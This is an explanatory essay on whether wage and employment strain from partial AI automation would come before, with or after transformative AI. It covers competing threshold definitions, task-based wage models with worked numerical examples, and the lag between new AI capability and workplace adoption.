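# Economic disruption from partial AI automation and its timing relative to transformative AI

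## Partial automation, thresholds and strain

In a partially automated economy, machines, including AI systems, do some of the tasks that people do for pay, while other tasks still need people. Partial automation can displace workers, lower wages in the occupations it reaches and reduce governments' tax revenue. Transformative AI is AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. It is an open question whether the harm from partial automation would come before, alongside or after transformative AI.

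Millions of office workers could lose work to AI years before any system can do everything that people do. Such a system could also arrive first, or so soon after the first layoffs that no separate period of office unemployment would show up in the statistics. Governments would have labour-market data to act on if the layoffs came years ahead, but little more than forecasts if the system came first.

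In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the apparent dispute over AI timelines to differing definitions. They add that people who share a definition and look at the same data still often reach very different conclusions.

### Tasks and jobs

Economists who study automation usually analyze work by task and treat a job as a bundle of tasks that one person does for pay. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's institute, defines a task as a type of work, such as reviewing a contract, and an instance as one performance of it. In its model, AI takes over a task instance by instance, so AI reviews some contracts in the same year that lawyers review others.

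*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) lists the top five tasks for economists in O\*NET, a US database of occupations: studying data, conducting and publishing research, compiling data to forecast trends, supervising projects, and teaching. Each task consists of smaller ones. Teaching economic theory, for example, involves planning a lecture, preparing slides, answering questions, grading problem sets and noticing when students look lost. A system that compiles the data and drafts the slides has automated parts of the job, but the university still needs someone to give the lecture. It may need fewer economists if each can teach more courses, or it may keep the same number and have them do more research.

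Estimates of job loss vary widely depending on whether researchers assess whole occupations or the tasks within them. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne asked experts to score 702 US occupations as wholes, and put 47% of them at high risk of computerisation. When Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn assessed the tasks within occupations instead, the high-risk share fell to between 9% and 14% across the OECD countries (*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, 2026). Both studies predate today's language models. For GPT-4, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal cite an estimate in *The Economics of Transformative AI* that 80% of US jobs would have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, but only 19% would have half or more affected.

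How closely a job's tasks are linked matters as well as how many there are. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) reviews theory in which AI can take one component out of a loosely connected job and leave the human a narrower one, while strong links between tasks can keep the whole job intact. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) adds that the order of the steps matters, because automating one step is more worthwhile if adjacent steps can join the same block of AI work. If a system can write a report but cannot check the figures beforehand or present the result afterwards, somebody has to hand the work over and take it back, and the employer may gain very little. In that model the gains arrive only once AI is good enough to make longer chains worthwhile, so a period of little change at work is weak evidence about what comes next.

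Technology also creates new work, which can offset displacement, meaning the loss of tasks or jobs to machines whether or not the worker later finds other work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) gives app developers and drone pilots as examples of such new work. But Korinek and Suh argue that if a new job like prompt engineering is broken into small enough pieces, every piece (defining an output, reading it, deciding whether to try again) existed before. If they are right, new jobs protect workers only until machines can do those pieces.

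### Partial and full automation

Korinek and Suh also distinguish partial from full automation formally. They order all tasks by complexity *i*, which they prefer to measure by the computing power a machine needs to do the task. *I* is the highest complexity that machines can handle, and the automation share, Φ(*I*), is the fraction of tasks below that level. Capital or labour can do those tasks, while only labour can do the rest. Automation is partial when the share is between 0 and 1, and full when it equals 1, meaning machines can perform every task that people do for pay. In their model, wages can fall well before the share reaches 1.

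Full automation may never happen. If human tasks have no upper limit of complexity, the automated share approaches 1 but never reaches it, and people always have something left to do. If there is a limit, as the brain's finite computing capacity suggests, a rising *I* passes it in finite time. Korinek and Suh work through both cases without choosing between them. They also note that a society may reserve some tasks, such as those of judges or priests, for humans even when machines could do them.

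Any figure for the share of tasks automated needs a base year, and careful definitions specify one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the economy has probably already automated more than 80% of the tasks people did in 1800, but people moved on to other tasks, and nobody now describes the economy as almost fully automated.

### Three thresholds

A threshold is a defined point at which AI counts as transformative. Writers use at least three, so a claim that strain will come "before transformative AI" means little unless the writer specifies which one.

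The broadest definition comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. It defines transformative AI, roughly, as AI that sets off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, which any one of several developments would satisfy. AI could do, unaided, everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It could perform, at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or over half of world wages. Or a technology built on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition.

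Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, complains that most readers imagine something too small. His charts of six measures of human well-being and empowerment over recorded history show a much larger change after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars. The central idea of the definition is still vague, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) includes the objection that it is far from obvious what it would mean for an advance in AI to set off change on that scale.

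The second threshold in common use is AI that can do nearly all human tasks, which most people call artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares companies' definitions. OpenAI's refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, Google DeepMind's to AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft's to matching human performance at all tasks. These definitions differ widely in both the share and the kind of tasks they cover. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, defines AGI by cognitive tasks, and expects robots that can do any human task to take longer than five years. AGI in his sense could therefore arrive while plumbers and nurses still had plenty of work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports a tighter threshold from forecasting and risk work, which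 is AI that could automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025, whether or not anyone has used it to do so.

The last threshold is a jump in economic growth, the only one of the three that official statistics could directly record. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) notes that the world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. At 30% a year, it would double every two to three years. In the full version of the report, published by Open Philanthropy, he mentions that his colleague Ajeya Cotra used "transformative AI" to mean AI that drives world output to grow by roughly 20–30% a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that there may be no sharp boundary on any single indicator at which AI becomes transformative.

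### Why the thresholds can fall at different dates

The clearest evidence comes from a survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Economists, AI professionals, forecasters with strong records and members of the public were asked to suppose "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do. Respondents were told that the scenario described what AI could do, and that regulation or the difficulty of integrating it might delay its use. The median economist then forecast US growth of 3.3% a year up to 2030 and 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, which is far below 20% even two decades after AI comes close to the all-tasks threshold.

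The 69 economists were forecasting conditions that nobody has observed, and they gave the rapid scenario only a 14% chance on average. The AI professionals in the same survey forecast 5.3% growth for the late 2040s. In the extreme scenario modeled by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, US growth reaches 15% a year by 2030, with AI doing less than half of cognitive work and robots playing no part. The forecast and the model differ on how capable AI affects an economy, and Karger and colleagues found that most of the expert disagreement was about this.

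There are reasons to expect some gap between AI capabilities and their economic effects. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, summarise work by the economist Ben Jones in which physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption hold back innovation even when machine intelligence is unlimited. AI researchers also seem to expect a gap. In a 2023 survey reported by Sarma and colleagues, their median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, and their median for full automation of labour was 2116. The survey is old for this field, and question wording alone can shift answers by ten to fifteen years, but the difference between these medians is much larger, at 69 years.

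Karnofsky's threshold could also come before the other two. He describes AI that analyses scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up science enormously, while lacking many ordinary human abilities. Automating the research that produces better AI systems could also bring a threshold forward, while most offices had barely changed.

### Strain

Strain is measurable economic harm from automation: higher unemployment, falling wages in the affected groups, lost tax revenue and overloaded benefit systems. It is distinct from the use of AI at work. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) describes a modest scenario from Korinek, Jones and colleagues in which people use AI for 4% of tasks across the US economy by 2030 and unemployment rises by only 0.1 percentage points. In their extreme scenario, AI does nearly a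 third of all work and unemployment reaches almost 12%. A survey of how many firms have bought AI tools would not show which of these scenarios was occurring.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues list several labour-market indicators: wages by skill group and occupation, job losses and job creation, unemployment, labour force participation (the share of adults in work or looking for it), and the labour share (the fraction of national income that goes to workers). Averages can mislead. In the extreme scenario, pay in cognitive work (management, professional, sales and office jobs) ends up 11.5% below where it would have been without AI, while pay in all other occupations ends up 34% above, so an average wage series would look healthy.

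Faster growth can raise public revenue while job displacement cuts it. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) work out the path of US federal debt under different mixes of faster productivity growth, wider inequality, displacement and a larger share of income for capital.

Measuring the strain caused by AI also requires estimating what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues expect labour force participation to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, but they attribute only about half of the fall, some 10 million jobs, to AI. An ageing population would account for much of the rest. Using the total fall to date the onset of strain would therefore place it too early.

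### The possible orders

Warning time is the interval between the onset of strain and a threshold. It is negative if the threshold comes first.

| Order | What it would look like | A published scenario close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Strain first | Office unemployment climbs for years while people still do most physical work and much office work. | Extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, measured against the all-tasks threshold |
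| Threshold first | AI can do nearly everything, but employers are slow to use it and job losses come later. | Rapid scenario of Karger and colleagues |
| Both together | New abilities, their use at work and mass displacement arrive within the same few years. | Full automation within five years, in Korinek and Suh |
| Strain without a threshold | A burst of automation costs many people work or pay, and then the remaining tasks prove much harder. | Burst of automation with a long tail of harder tasks, in Korinek and Suh |
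| Neither | AI spreads as an ordinary tool while jobs and growth stay near their trends. | Modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues |

The same future can fall in a different row depending on the threshold. In the extreme scenario, annual growth is 15% by 2030, about six times the recent US rate, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is out of a job. Someone using Karnofsky's comparison could reasonably say that transformative AI had arrived together with the strain. Under the growth threshold, it would still be some way off. It would be even further off under the all-tasks threshold, because people would still be doing more than half of cognitive work and all of the physical work they do now.

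### Extent and speed

Whether automation is partial or full depends on how much work machines can do. Partial automation could displace workers gradually, over a decade or more, or suddenly, within a few years, so it is not necessarily slow or mild.

Korinek and Suh's four simulations cover every combination of partial or full automation and gradual or sudden change. In "business as usual", machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each period, so automation stays partial and gradual, and wages keep rising. Full automation comes after twenty years in their baseline AGI scenario and after five in the aggressive one, and wages collapse in both as it approaches. In the fourth simulation, automation is sudden but partial because AI rapidly automates a large block of cognitive work and then meets a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse there too, then recover once the economy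 has built up enough capital to make labour scarce again, but the later recovery doesn't help workers who need a wage in the meantime.

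## Why wages can rise with automation and then fall before it is complete

In Korinek and Suh's model, automating a task has two opposing effects on wages. The upward effect is stronger while machines do a modest share of the work. The downward effect grows with that share and can become the stronger one while people still do many tasks that machines cannot do. Wages can therefore collapse years before full automation, or even if full automation never happens.

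### Two effects on the wage

The model economy combines all its tasks into a single output. The tasks are complements, so extra work on one makes up poorly for missing work on another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can stand in for another, and Korinek and Suh generally assume it is below 1. One unit of capital can replace one unit of labour on any task within the automation share, Φ, but on no others.

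Suppose machines take over one more task. Abundant capital now does work that used to occupy scarce labour, so output rises. Because output also depends on the tasks that people still do, an hour of human work becomes more valuable. Economists call this the productivity effect. At the same time, the people who did the automated task have to move to the remaining human tasks. With more workers on those tasks, an extra hour of work adds less output than before, which is the displacement effect.

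A law firm is a rough example. When software takes over contract review, the firm can handle more clients, and its lawyers' time in court becomes the limit on its business, so they can charge more for that time. If software later takes over everything except court appearances, all lawyers turn to court work, and there isn't enough of it to keep fees up.

When few tasks are automated, the displacement effect is small because displaced workers spread out over nearly all the tasks in the economy. As the automation share approaches 1, the displacement effect grows without limit because the whole workforce crowds into the few tasks that remain. Meanwhile, the productivity effect shrinks because the same capital has to cover more tasks. So as the automation share increases, the wage rises, peaks before full automation, and then falls.

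### When labour stops being scarce

Labour is scarce, and earns more than capital, as long as there is more capital on each automated task than labour on each human task. With *K* units of capital and *L* units of labour, the two amounts are *K*/Φ and *L*/(1 − Φ). They become equal when

Φ = (*K*/*L*) / (1 + *K*/*L*)

This automation share is the scarcity limit. Beyond it, there are too few human-only tasks to occupy all workers, so employers put some of them on tasks machines can also do. A worker and a unit of capital are then interchangeable, and the wage drops to what a unit of capital earns, which in the model is the general productivity level, *A*.

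An economy with equal amounts of capital and labour reaches the limit when machines can do half of all tasks. One with ten times as much capital as labour reaches it when machines can do ten elevenths of tasks, or about 91%.

The elasticity of substitution doesn't appear in the formula. Production in this model can't do without any of the human tasks, however few remain, but labour still stops being scarce because too many people are available to do them. The model therefore doesn't support the common argument that human work will keep its value because production can't do without it.

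### A worked example

Korinek and Suh illustrate the hump with an economy in which *K* = 10, *L* = 1 and σ = 0.2, so tasks are strong complements. Below the scarcity limit, the wage in their model is

*w* = *A*^((σ−1)/σ) × (*Y*/*L*)^(1/σ) × (1 − Φ)^(1/σ)

where *Y* is output. With *A* = 1 and the other values filled in, this simplifies to

*w* = [*Y* × (1 − Φ)]^5, with *Y* = [Φ^5/10,000 + (1 − Φ)^5]^(−1/4)

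At an automation share of 0.82, output is about 8.16. Multiplying output by the remaining 0.18 gives 1.468, and raising that to the fifth power gives a wage of 6.8. The same calculation gives the wage at other automation shares.

| Automation share | Capital per automated task | Labour per human task | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.50 | 20.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
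| 0.82 | 12.2 | 5.6 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| 0.85 | 11.8 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| 0.90 | 11.1 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| 10/11 (0.909) | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 1.0 |

The wage peaks when the automated share is about 82%, then falls by 85% as that share rises another nine percentage points, while output grows by a third. Workers receive 84% of output at the peak and 9% at the scarcity limit, where they earn exactly what they would in an economy with no machines.

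Wages rise fastest just before they fall, from 4.5 at an automated share of 0.70 to 6.6 at 0.80. Extrapolating from that rise would give badly wrong predictions, so past wage growth is poor evidence that more automation is safe.

Once 10/11 of tasks are automated, automating the rest leaves output at 11 and the wage at 1. With capital fixed, the economy could cross the all-tasks threshold, where AI can do nearly everything that people do, without any change in wages.

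The numbers depend heavily on the inputs. If capital and labour are equal and σ is 0.5, a case that Korinek and Suh also plot, the same formulas give a peak wage of about 1.46 at an automation share of only 0.29. The wage falls back to 1.0 by a share of one half. This peak is much earlier and much lower, and the fall from it is less than a third.

### The race between automation and capital

The example's least realistic assumption is that capital stays at 10. Automation raises the return on capital, so people invest more. The new machines, buildings and computing power make labour scarcer again, which raises the scarcity limit.

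At a share of 0.90, doubling capital from 10 units to 20 raises the wage in the example from 1.6 to 12.0. It also raises the scarcity limit from 91% to 95%. Whether workers gain or lose from a given amount of automation therefore depends on how much capital the economy has built by then. Korinek and Suh describe the outcome as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

The paper models a case in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year and some tasks always remain. With the paper's parameter values, wages grow forever if that fraction is below 18% a year, and they grow fastest at 9%. Above 18%, automation outpaces investment, the economy crosses the scarcity limit and wages stagnate at the level of *A*.

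The 18% figure is the long-run growth rate of capital in this model. It is about six times the growth rate of the world economy since 1900, so these parameter values are very favorable to workers. If capital could grow by only 5% a year, any pace of automation above 5% would cause the wage collapse.

In the model, wages stay between two extreme paths no matter how a forward-looking household chooses to save. On the lower path, capital never grows, and wages fall back to *A* before machines can do every task. On the upper path, capital adjusts instantly to each advance, and wages rise until full automation, when they immediately drop to *A*. The warning time, from the wage peak to full automation, can therefore be anything from zero to its length on the lower path. Faster investment keeps wages higher before full automation but shortens the warning.

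### Four simulated transitions

Korinek and Suh run four simulations from the same starting point, where machines can already do 60.8% of tasks, capital is 4.6 times labour, σ is 0.5, and workers receive 66% of income. The scarcity limit at the start is therefore 82%.

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | They take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and some always remain. | Wages rise roughly in step with output, at about 2% a year. |
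| Baseline AGI | They can do everything after 20 years. | Wages grow slightly, then collapse before full automation. |
| Aggressive AGI | They can do everything after 5 years. | Wages collapse after about 3 years. |
| Bout of automation | They take over a large block of tasks quickly, and a long tail of harder ones remains. | Wages collapse early and start to recover around year 9. |

With these parameters, the wage starts at about 1.4 and is 0.5 after a collapse, a loss of nearly two thirds. Output grows strongly in the meantime. Once machines can do everything, the economy's growth settles at 18% a year.

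In the aggressive scenario, the automation share rises by about eight percentage points a year, so it reaches the scarcity limit in roughly the third year, before investment can raise the limit by much. Wages collapse about two years before full automation. In the baseline scenario, the labour share starts to fall rapidly after about year 14, six years before full automation. But Korinek and Suh assumed that full automation takes 5 years in the aggressive scenario and 20 in the baseline. They took these figures from a guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

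The bout of automation is the most important of the four scenarios for the order of events, because it brings severe strain even though machines never take over all tasks. People may keep the harder tasks for legal or cultural reasons. The first few years look much like the aggressive scenario, because the economy has too little capital for the number of tasks machines can suddenly do. Capital catches up around year 9, and wages start to grow. If wages collapse at about the same time as in the aggressive scenario, workers spend about six years on sharply lower pay.

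People living through those first years could not tell from wages which of the two scenarios they were in. A wage collapse alone is therefore weak evidence that full automation is close. A government that took it as a sign of full automation might restructure its whole tax and benefit system for a world without work when people needed only several years of income support.

Some extensions of the model change the timing. Sudden progress might require a particular kind of capital, such as computing power, that doesn't exist yet. Until enough is built, people keep doing tasks that machines could do. Wages fall as the computing power is added, and rise again once machines have fully taken over those tasks. So the fall in wages would follow the building of data centres more closely than the release of new AI systems.

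Another extension adds an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, which receives 10% of income. Even in the gentle scenario, where automation proceeds at the business-as-usual pace, wages then peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25, although people still have tasks to do. This happens because the fixed input slows capital accumulation, so automation outpaces it.

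### Models in which the remaining human work gains value

Other economists also assume that tasks are complements but are more hopeful about partial automation. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model a worker whose output depends on the qualities of their tasks multiplied together, so one badly done task can ruin the rest. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

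Suppose a job has two tasks, the quality of each equals the hours the worker spends on it, and output is the product of the two qualities. A worker with eight hours splits them evenly and produces 4 × 4 = 16. If a machine can do one task at quality 4, the worker spends all eight hours on the other, and output rises to 4 × 8 = 32. Even a machine half as good as the worker, at quality 2, would keep output at 16. Replacing the worker in the second task is now much harder, because a machine would have to match a quality of 8 instead of 4.

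Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation because automation makes the bottleneck tasks more valuable. They also conclude that the usual indices of exposure to AI overstate displacement, because the indices add up the risk to each task separately, while in a job with such bottlenecks automating one task changes the case for automating the next. They also find that employers may have to automate several tasks together or none, so that smooth improvement in AI produces sudden changes at work.

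*Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, describes a similar jump with a different cause. It is about jobs in which doing one task makes a person better at related ones, as when a manager who reads the raw reports makes better decisions. Automating the first few tasks in such a cluster has little or no effect on output, because people keep doing some of them for the practice. Automating the rest has a larger effect.

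The O-ring result assumes that a job's tasks are fixed, but employers can change them. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, automation splits a job in two when the machine has standardised interfaces, so that anyone can continue the work where it stops. It can widen a job when running the machine takes knowledge that only the jobholder has. A worker whose job splits may not keep the valuable half.

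### Weak links across the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same reasoning to whole economies. They call tasks "weak links" because the scarcest ones limit total output. If AI did all the work that software does now, infinitely well, US output would rise by only about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, because software is about 2% of the economy. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by about 18% at their preferred elasticity of 0.3.

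That second figure is very sensitive to the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5 the gain is 50%, and at 0.75 output more than triples. The calculation also holds the other tasks fixed, so it leaves out any work that displaced office workers could do there. If they moved into care work or construction, output would rise by more.

In the long run, capital's share of income depends on whether some tasks stay human forever. Jones and Tonetti simulate three cases. If machines never manage the last few per cent of tasks, capital's share eventually falls to zero, because nearly all the value goes to the people who do those tasks. If machines can do everything within a finite time, capital's share rises to 100% and growth explodes. In the third case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and capital's share stays around 36%.

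If AI continues past patterns, the growth paths of the three cases are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Growth rises slowly to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend. So even decades of growth data might not show whether the economy was heading for full automation.

If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and becomes infinite around 2060. Because 4.2% is already well above recent US growth, this calibration is better taken as an extreme case than as a description of the current economy.

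Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines could do 33% of tasks in the US private business sector in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Over that period, 87% of productivity growth depended on automating new tasks, yet the labour share fell only moderately, which is encouraging for workers so far. But the estimates of automated tasks come from asking ChatGPT to research the question, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation were half as high, their lower bound on how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

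Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, try to locate real economies on the hump. They prove that in a competitive economy the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per worker. If the actual labour share is above that level, more automation lowers it but still raises the average wage. They estimate that the labour share is above that level in all twelve industrialised countries they study. For the United States, a 1% fall in the labour share is associated with wages about 2.4% higher, and the falling share accounts for about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

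If that is right, these countries were still on the rising side when the data ended, in 2019 to 2021. The peak could still have been close, since wages in the worked example rise fastest just before it. The estimate describes gradual change, in which the labour share fell by about 0.1% a year, so it is a weak guide to a year in which AI takes over several per cent of all tasks. It is also an average, and Autor and Kausik warn that wages in some sectors could fall while the average rises.

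### Partial automation as the cheapest outcome

Cost is another reason to expect human work to last. In Korinek and Suh's model, a machine either can or can't do a task, whereas in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), firms choose how accurate to make an AI system. Performance improves predictably with more data, computing power and model size, but with diminishing returns, so good accuracy may be cheap and near-perfect accuracy extremely expensive. A firm minimizing total cost therefore often settles for less accuracy and pays people to handle whatever the system leaves uncertain.

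They estimate the costs for computer vision, which has plenty of data on how performance scales. They combined 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations with a survey of 3,778 experts, who said how accurate the work needed to be. When each firm develops its own system, it is worth automating work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, and most of the saving comes from partial automation. They argue that partial automation will often be permanent rather than a step toward replacing people entirely.

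This gives workers only limited protection, for two reasons. First, the 11% figure applies when each firm pays the full development cost itself. The share rises sharply when one provider serves all firms, which is how most commercial language models are supplied. Second, firms that do adopt such a system typically automate the large majority of the task.

Their definition of partial automation also applies to a single task. If AI permanently does 90% of a task and a person checks the rest, the task is never fully automated, but the employer may need only one worker where it had ten. Their results make full automation look less likely, especially for complex tasks that few firms share. They are much weaker evidence about whether the economic strain will be mild.

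### What the disagreement turns on

These models differ partly in how many hard tasks lie at the far end of the complexity scale, and how hard they are. If human abilities have an upper limit that machines can pass, wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model however much people save. With a thick enough tail of hard tasks, wages can rise forever. Jones and Tonetti suggest candidates for this tail, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. Most of these tasks are physical or social, which doesn't help an office worker who can't do them. In their simulation, the paths with and without a permanent tail look the same for 75 years, so the tail's existence is more an assumption than a finding.

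The models also differ in whether capital becomes more productive. In the worked example, a unit of capital does as much on a given task in the last row of the table as in the first. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines keep getting better at the tasks they already do, which helps human workers much as having more machines would. The gradual wage gains in their history come from this improvement. A sudden jump in what AI can do, with computing power lagging behind, is closer to the bout of automation.

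The assumption I would expect to matter soonest in practice is whether workers can move between tasks.

In Korinek and Suh's basic model, every worker can do every job, so a displaced accountant can immediately become an electrician and earn the same wage as other electricians. Nobody is ever unemployed, and any harm to workers comes through lower wages. Real workers take longer to change jobs and can't always switch to very different work, so the average wage can rise while some groups are already worse off.

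They loosen this assumption in an extension where workers differ in the most complex task they can perform. Once machines pass a worker's level, that worker's pay drops to *A*, and the loss is greatest for those whose skills were most valuable. Workers above that level become scarcer and earn more. If the tail of complex tasks never ends, pay grows without bound for a shrinking group at the top, while nearly everyone else's falls to *A*.

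*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) finds that some workers lose from the start. It divides workers into those whose work AI can do, such as routine coders and translators, those needed to build AI, and those in neither group, such as doctors and teachers. Once AI is productive enough to compete with the first group, that group's wages fall in absolute terms while total output rises. The wages of AI builders grow faster than output, and those of doctors and teachers grow at the same rate as output. The wages of coders and translators do not rise before they fall, because they follow the falling price of AI regardless of how many of these workers there are.

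In the model, wages fall only if building AI requires specialists. Otherwise, all wages would rise with output. A monopoly in AI would make the fall smaller, because the monopolist would charge more and displace fewer people, but the economy would also be smaller.

Jobs also contain many tasks, and people keep a job until machines can do all its essential tasks. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), a job with τ core tasks is fully automated with probability β^τ, where β is the automation share. With ten core tasks per job, people would still hold 65% of jobs at a share of 0.90, but fewer than 10% at 0.99. Near full automation, total labour income and the number of human jobs shrink at the same rate, so average pay in the remaining jobs need not fall even as labour income disappears. The calculation assumes that hard tasks are scattered randomly across jobs.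 They probably cluster in certain jobs, in which case the other jobs would be automated sooner.

### Order without dates

In Korinek and Suh's basic model, wages collapse no later than the point at which machines can do every task, because the model assumes that employers automate a task as soon as machines can do it profitably. This rules out an economy in which AI can do nearly everything while offices carry on as before. Their extensions allow such a delay when there is too little computing power or when society chooses to leave some tasks to people for a while.

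Economic strain could also come without any threshold, as in the bout of automation. It could also affect particular groups long before the average wage starts to fall, as in Jackson and Kanik's model.

The growth threshold is harder to place. Korinek and Suh add a research sector in which machines can also do part of the work of finding new ideas, and show that growth can explode before machines can do everything. Wages then rise with the general level of technology, even after a collapse. Their proof sets the elasticity of substitution to 1, at which plentiful machine work can compensate for scarce human work. At the much lower elasticity that Jones and Tonetti use, growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise argues that faster growth has to wait until the vast majority of weak links are gone. If tasks are strong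 complements, the growth threshold comes late, which leaves more time for strain before it.

None of these models predicts when wages will peak. To estimate that, a forecaster would need to know today's automation share, how fast it is rising and how fast capital is growing. Even today's share is disputed. Korinek and Suh start their simulations at 61%, chosen to match the labour share, while Jones and Tonetti put the US private business sector at 81% in 2023. The worked example isn't calibrated to any real economy, but in it wages would still have a long way to rise at 61%, whereas 81% is about one percentage point below the automation share at which they peak.

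## How long a new AI capability takes to change workplaces

Employers take longer to automate a task than Korinek and Suh's basic model assumes, sometimes decades longer. The delay between AI being able to do a task and firms widely using it for that task is called the diffusion lag. A long lag postpones displacement without slowing AI progress, which makes it more likely that AI will be able to do all tasks before the strain begins.

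### From a working system to a firm that relies on it

An AI system that assesses insurance claims has to be reliable on the insurer's own cases, including strange ones that no test covered, and this alone can take a very long time. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that people still predict criminal and insurance risk with decades-old statistical techniques. They write that in such fields "AI diffusion lags decades behind innovation" (quoted in the newsletter The Deep View). They attribute this lag mainly to safety, because it is hard to anticipate every situation that a complex model will meet.

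The system also has to be cheap enough to run on every claim. Operating costs are holding back AI use at several companies, according to FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026*.

Next, someone has to connect the system to the claims database, give it the right permissions and teach staff when to overrule it. Many firms that use AI have not got this far. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its US small-business programme in August 2026 and found that 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). Owners who took a business course are probably keener on AI than most, so both figures are likely too high for small firms in general.

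Even a well-connected system saves little if the work around it stays the same. If it assesses an insurance claim in seconds but a manager still signs off every payment, claims pile up waiting for the manager. The insurer gains a lot only when it changes who approves what, which is usually also when it finds it needs fewer claims staff.

Finally, someone has to be responsible when the system wrongly refuses a claim. In medicine, liability strongly affects which tasks people hand over. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but for tasks like transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation all discourage doctors from going further.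 Chatbots have improved a great deal since 2024, but those rules change slowly.

### The productivity J-curve

Most of the work of adapting a workplace to AI costs money before it brings any in. For example, a firm might have 100 workers who make 100 units a year. In the first year, ten of them clean up data, retrain colleagues and redesign the workflow, so the firm makes 90 units and its measured output per worker falls by 10%. By the third year, all 100 are back in production and make 120 units.

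Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve because a graph of measured productivity dips before it climbs. Redesigning a workflow is an investment, like buying a machine, but productivity statistics mostly leave it out. As a result, they understate the firm's productivity during the dip and later show a sudden gain that comes partly from investments the firm made years earlier.

Information technology is the usual precedent. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that heavy IT spending from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only when workplaces also reorganised workflows, developed new skills and made decisions less centrally.

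During the dip in a productivity J-curve, a firm needs at least as many people as before, so its productivity and payroll figures don't show that displacement is coming. A technology that never raises productivity produces the same flat figures, so nobody can confirm a J-curve until productivity starts to rise.

### A rule for the order of events

A simple rule shows how the lag affects the order. It is only an illustration and comes from no published model.

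Count only the tasks that people do today, so that the automation share starts at 0, and suppose it rises steadily to 1 over *T* years. Firms start using AI for each task *D* years after AI becomes able to do it. Strain starts when firms use AI for a fraction *x* of the tasks. Capability reaches *x* after *xT* years and use reaches it *D* years later, while the all-tasks threshold comes at year *T*. So

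warning time = *T* − (*xT* + *D*) = (1 − *x*)*T* − *D*

and strain comes first only if *D* is less than (1 − *x*)*T*.

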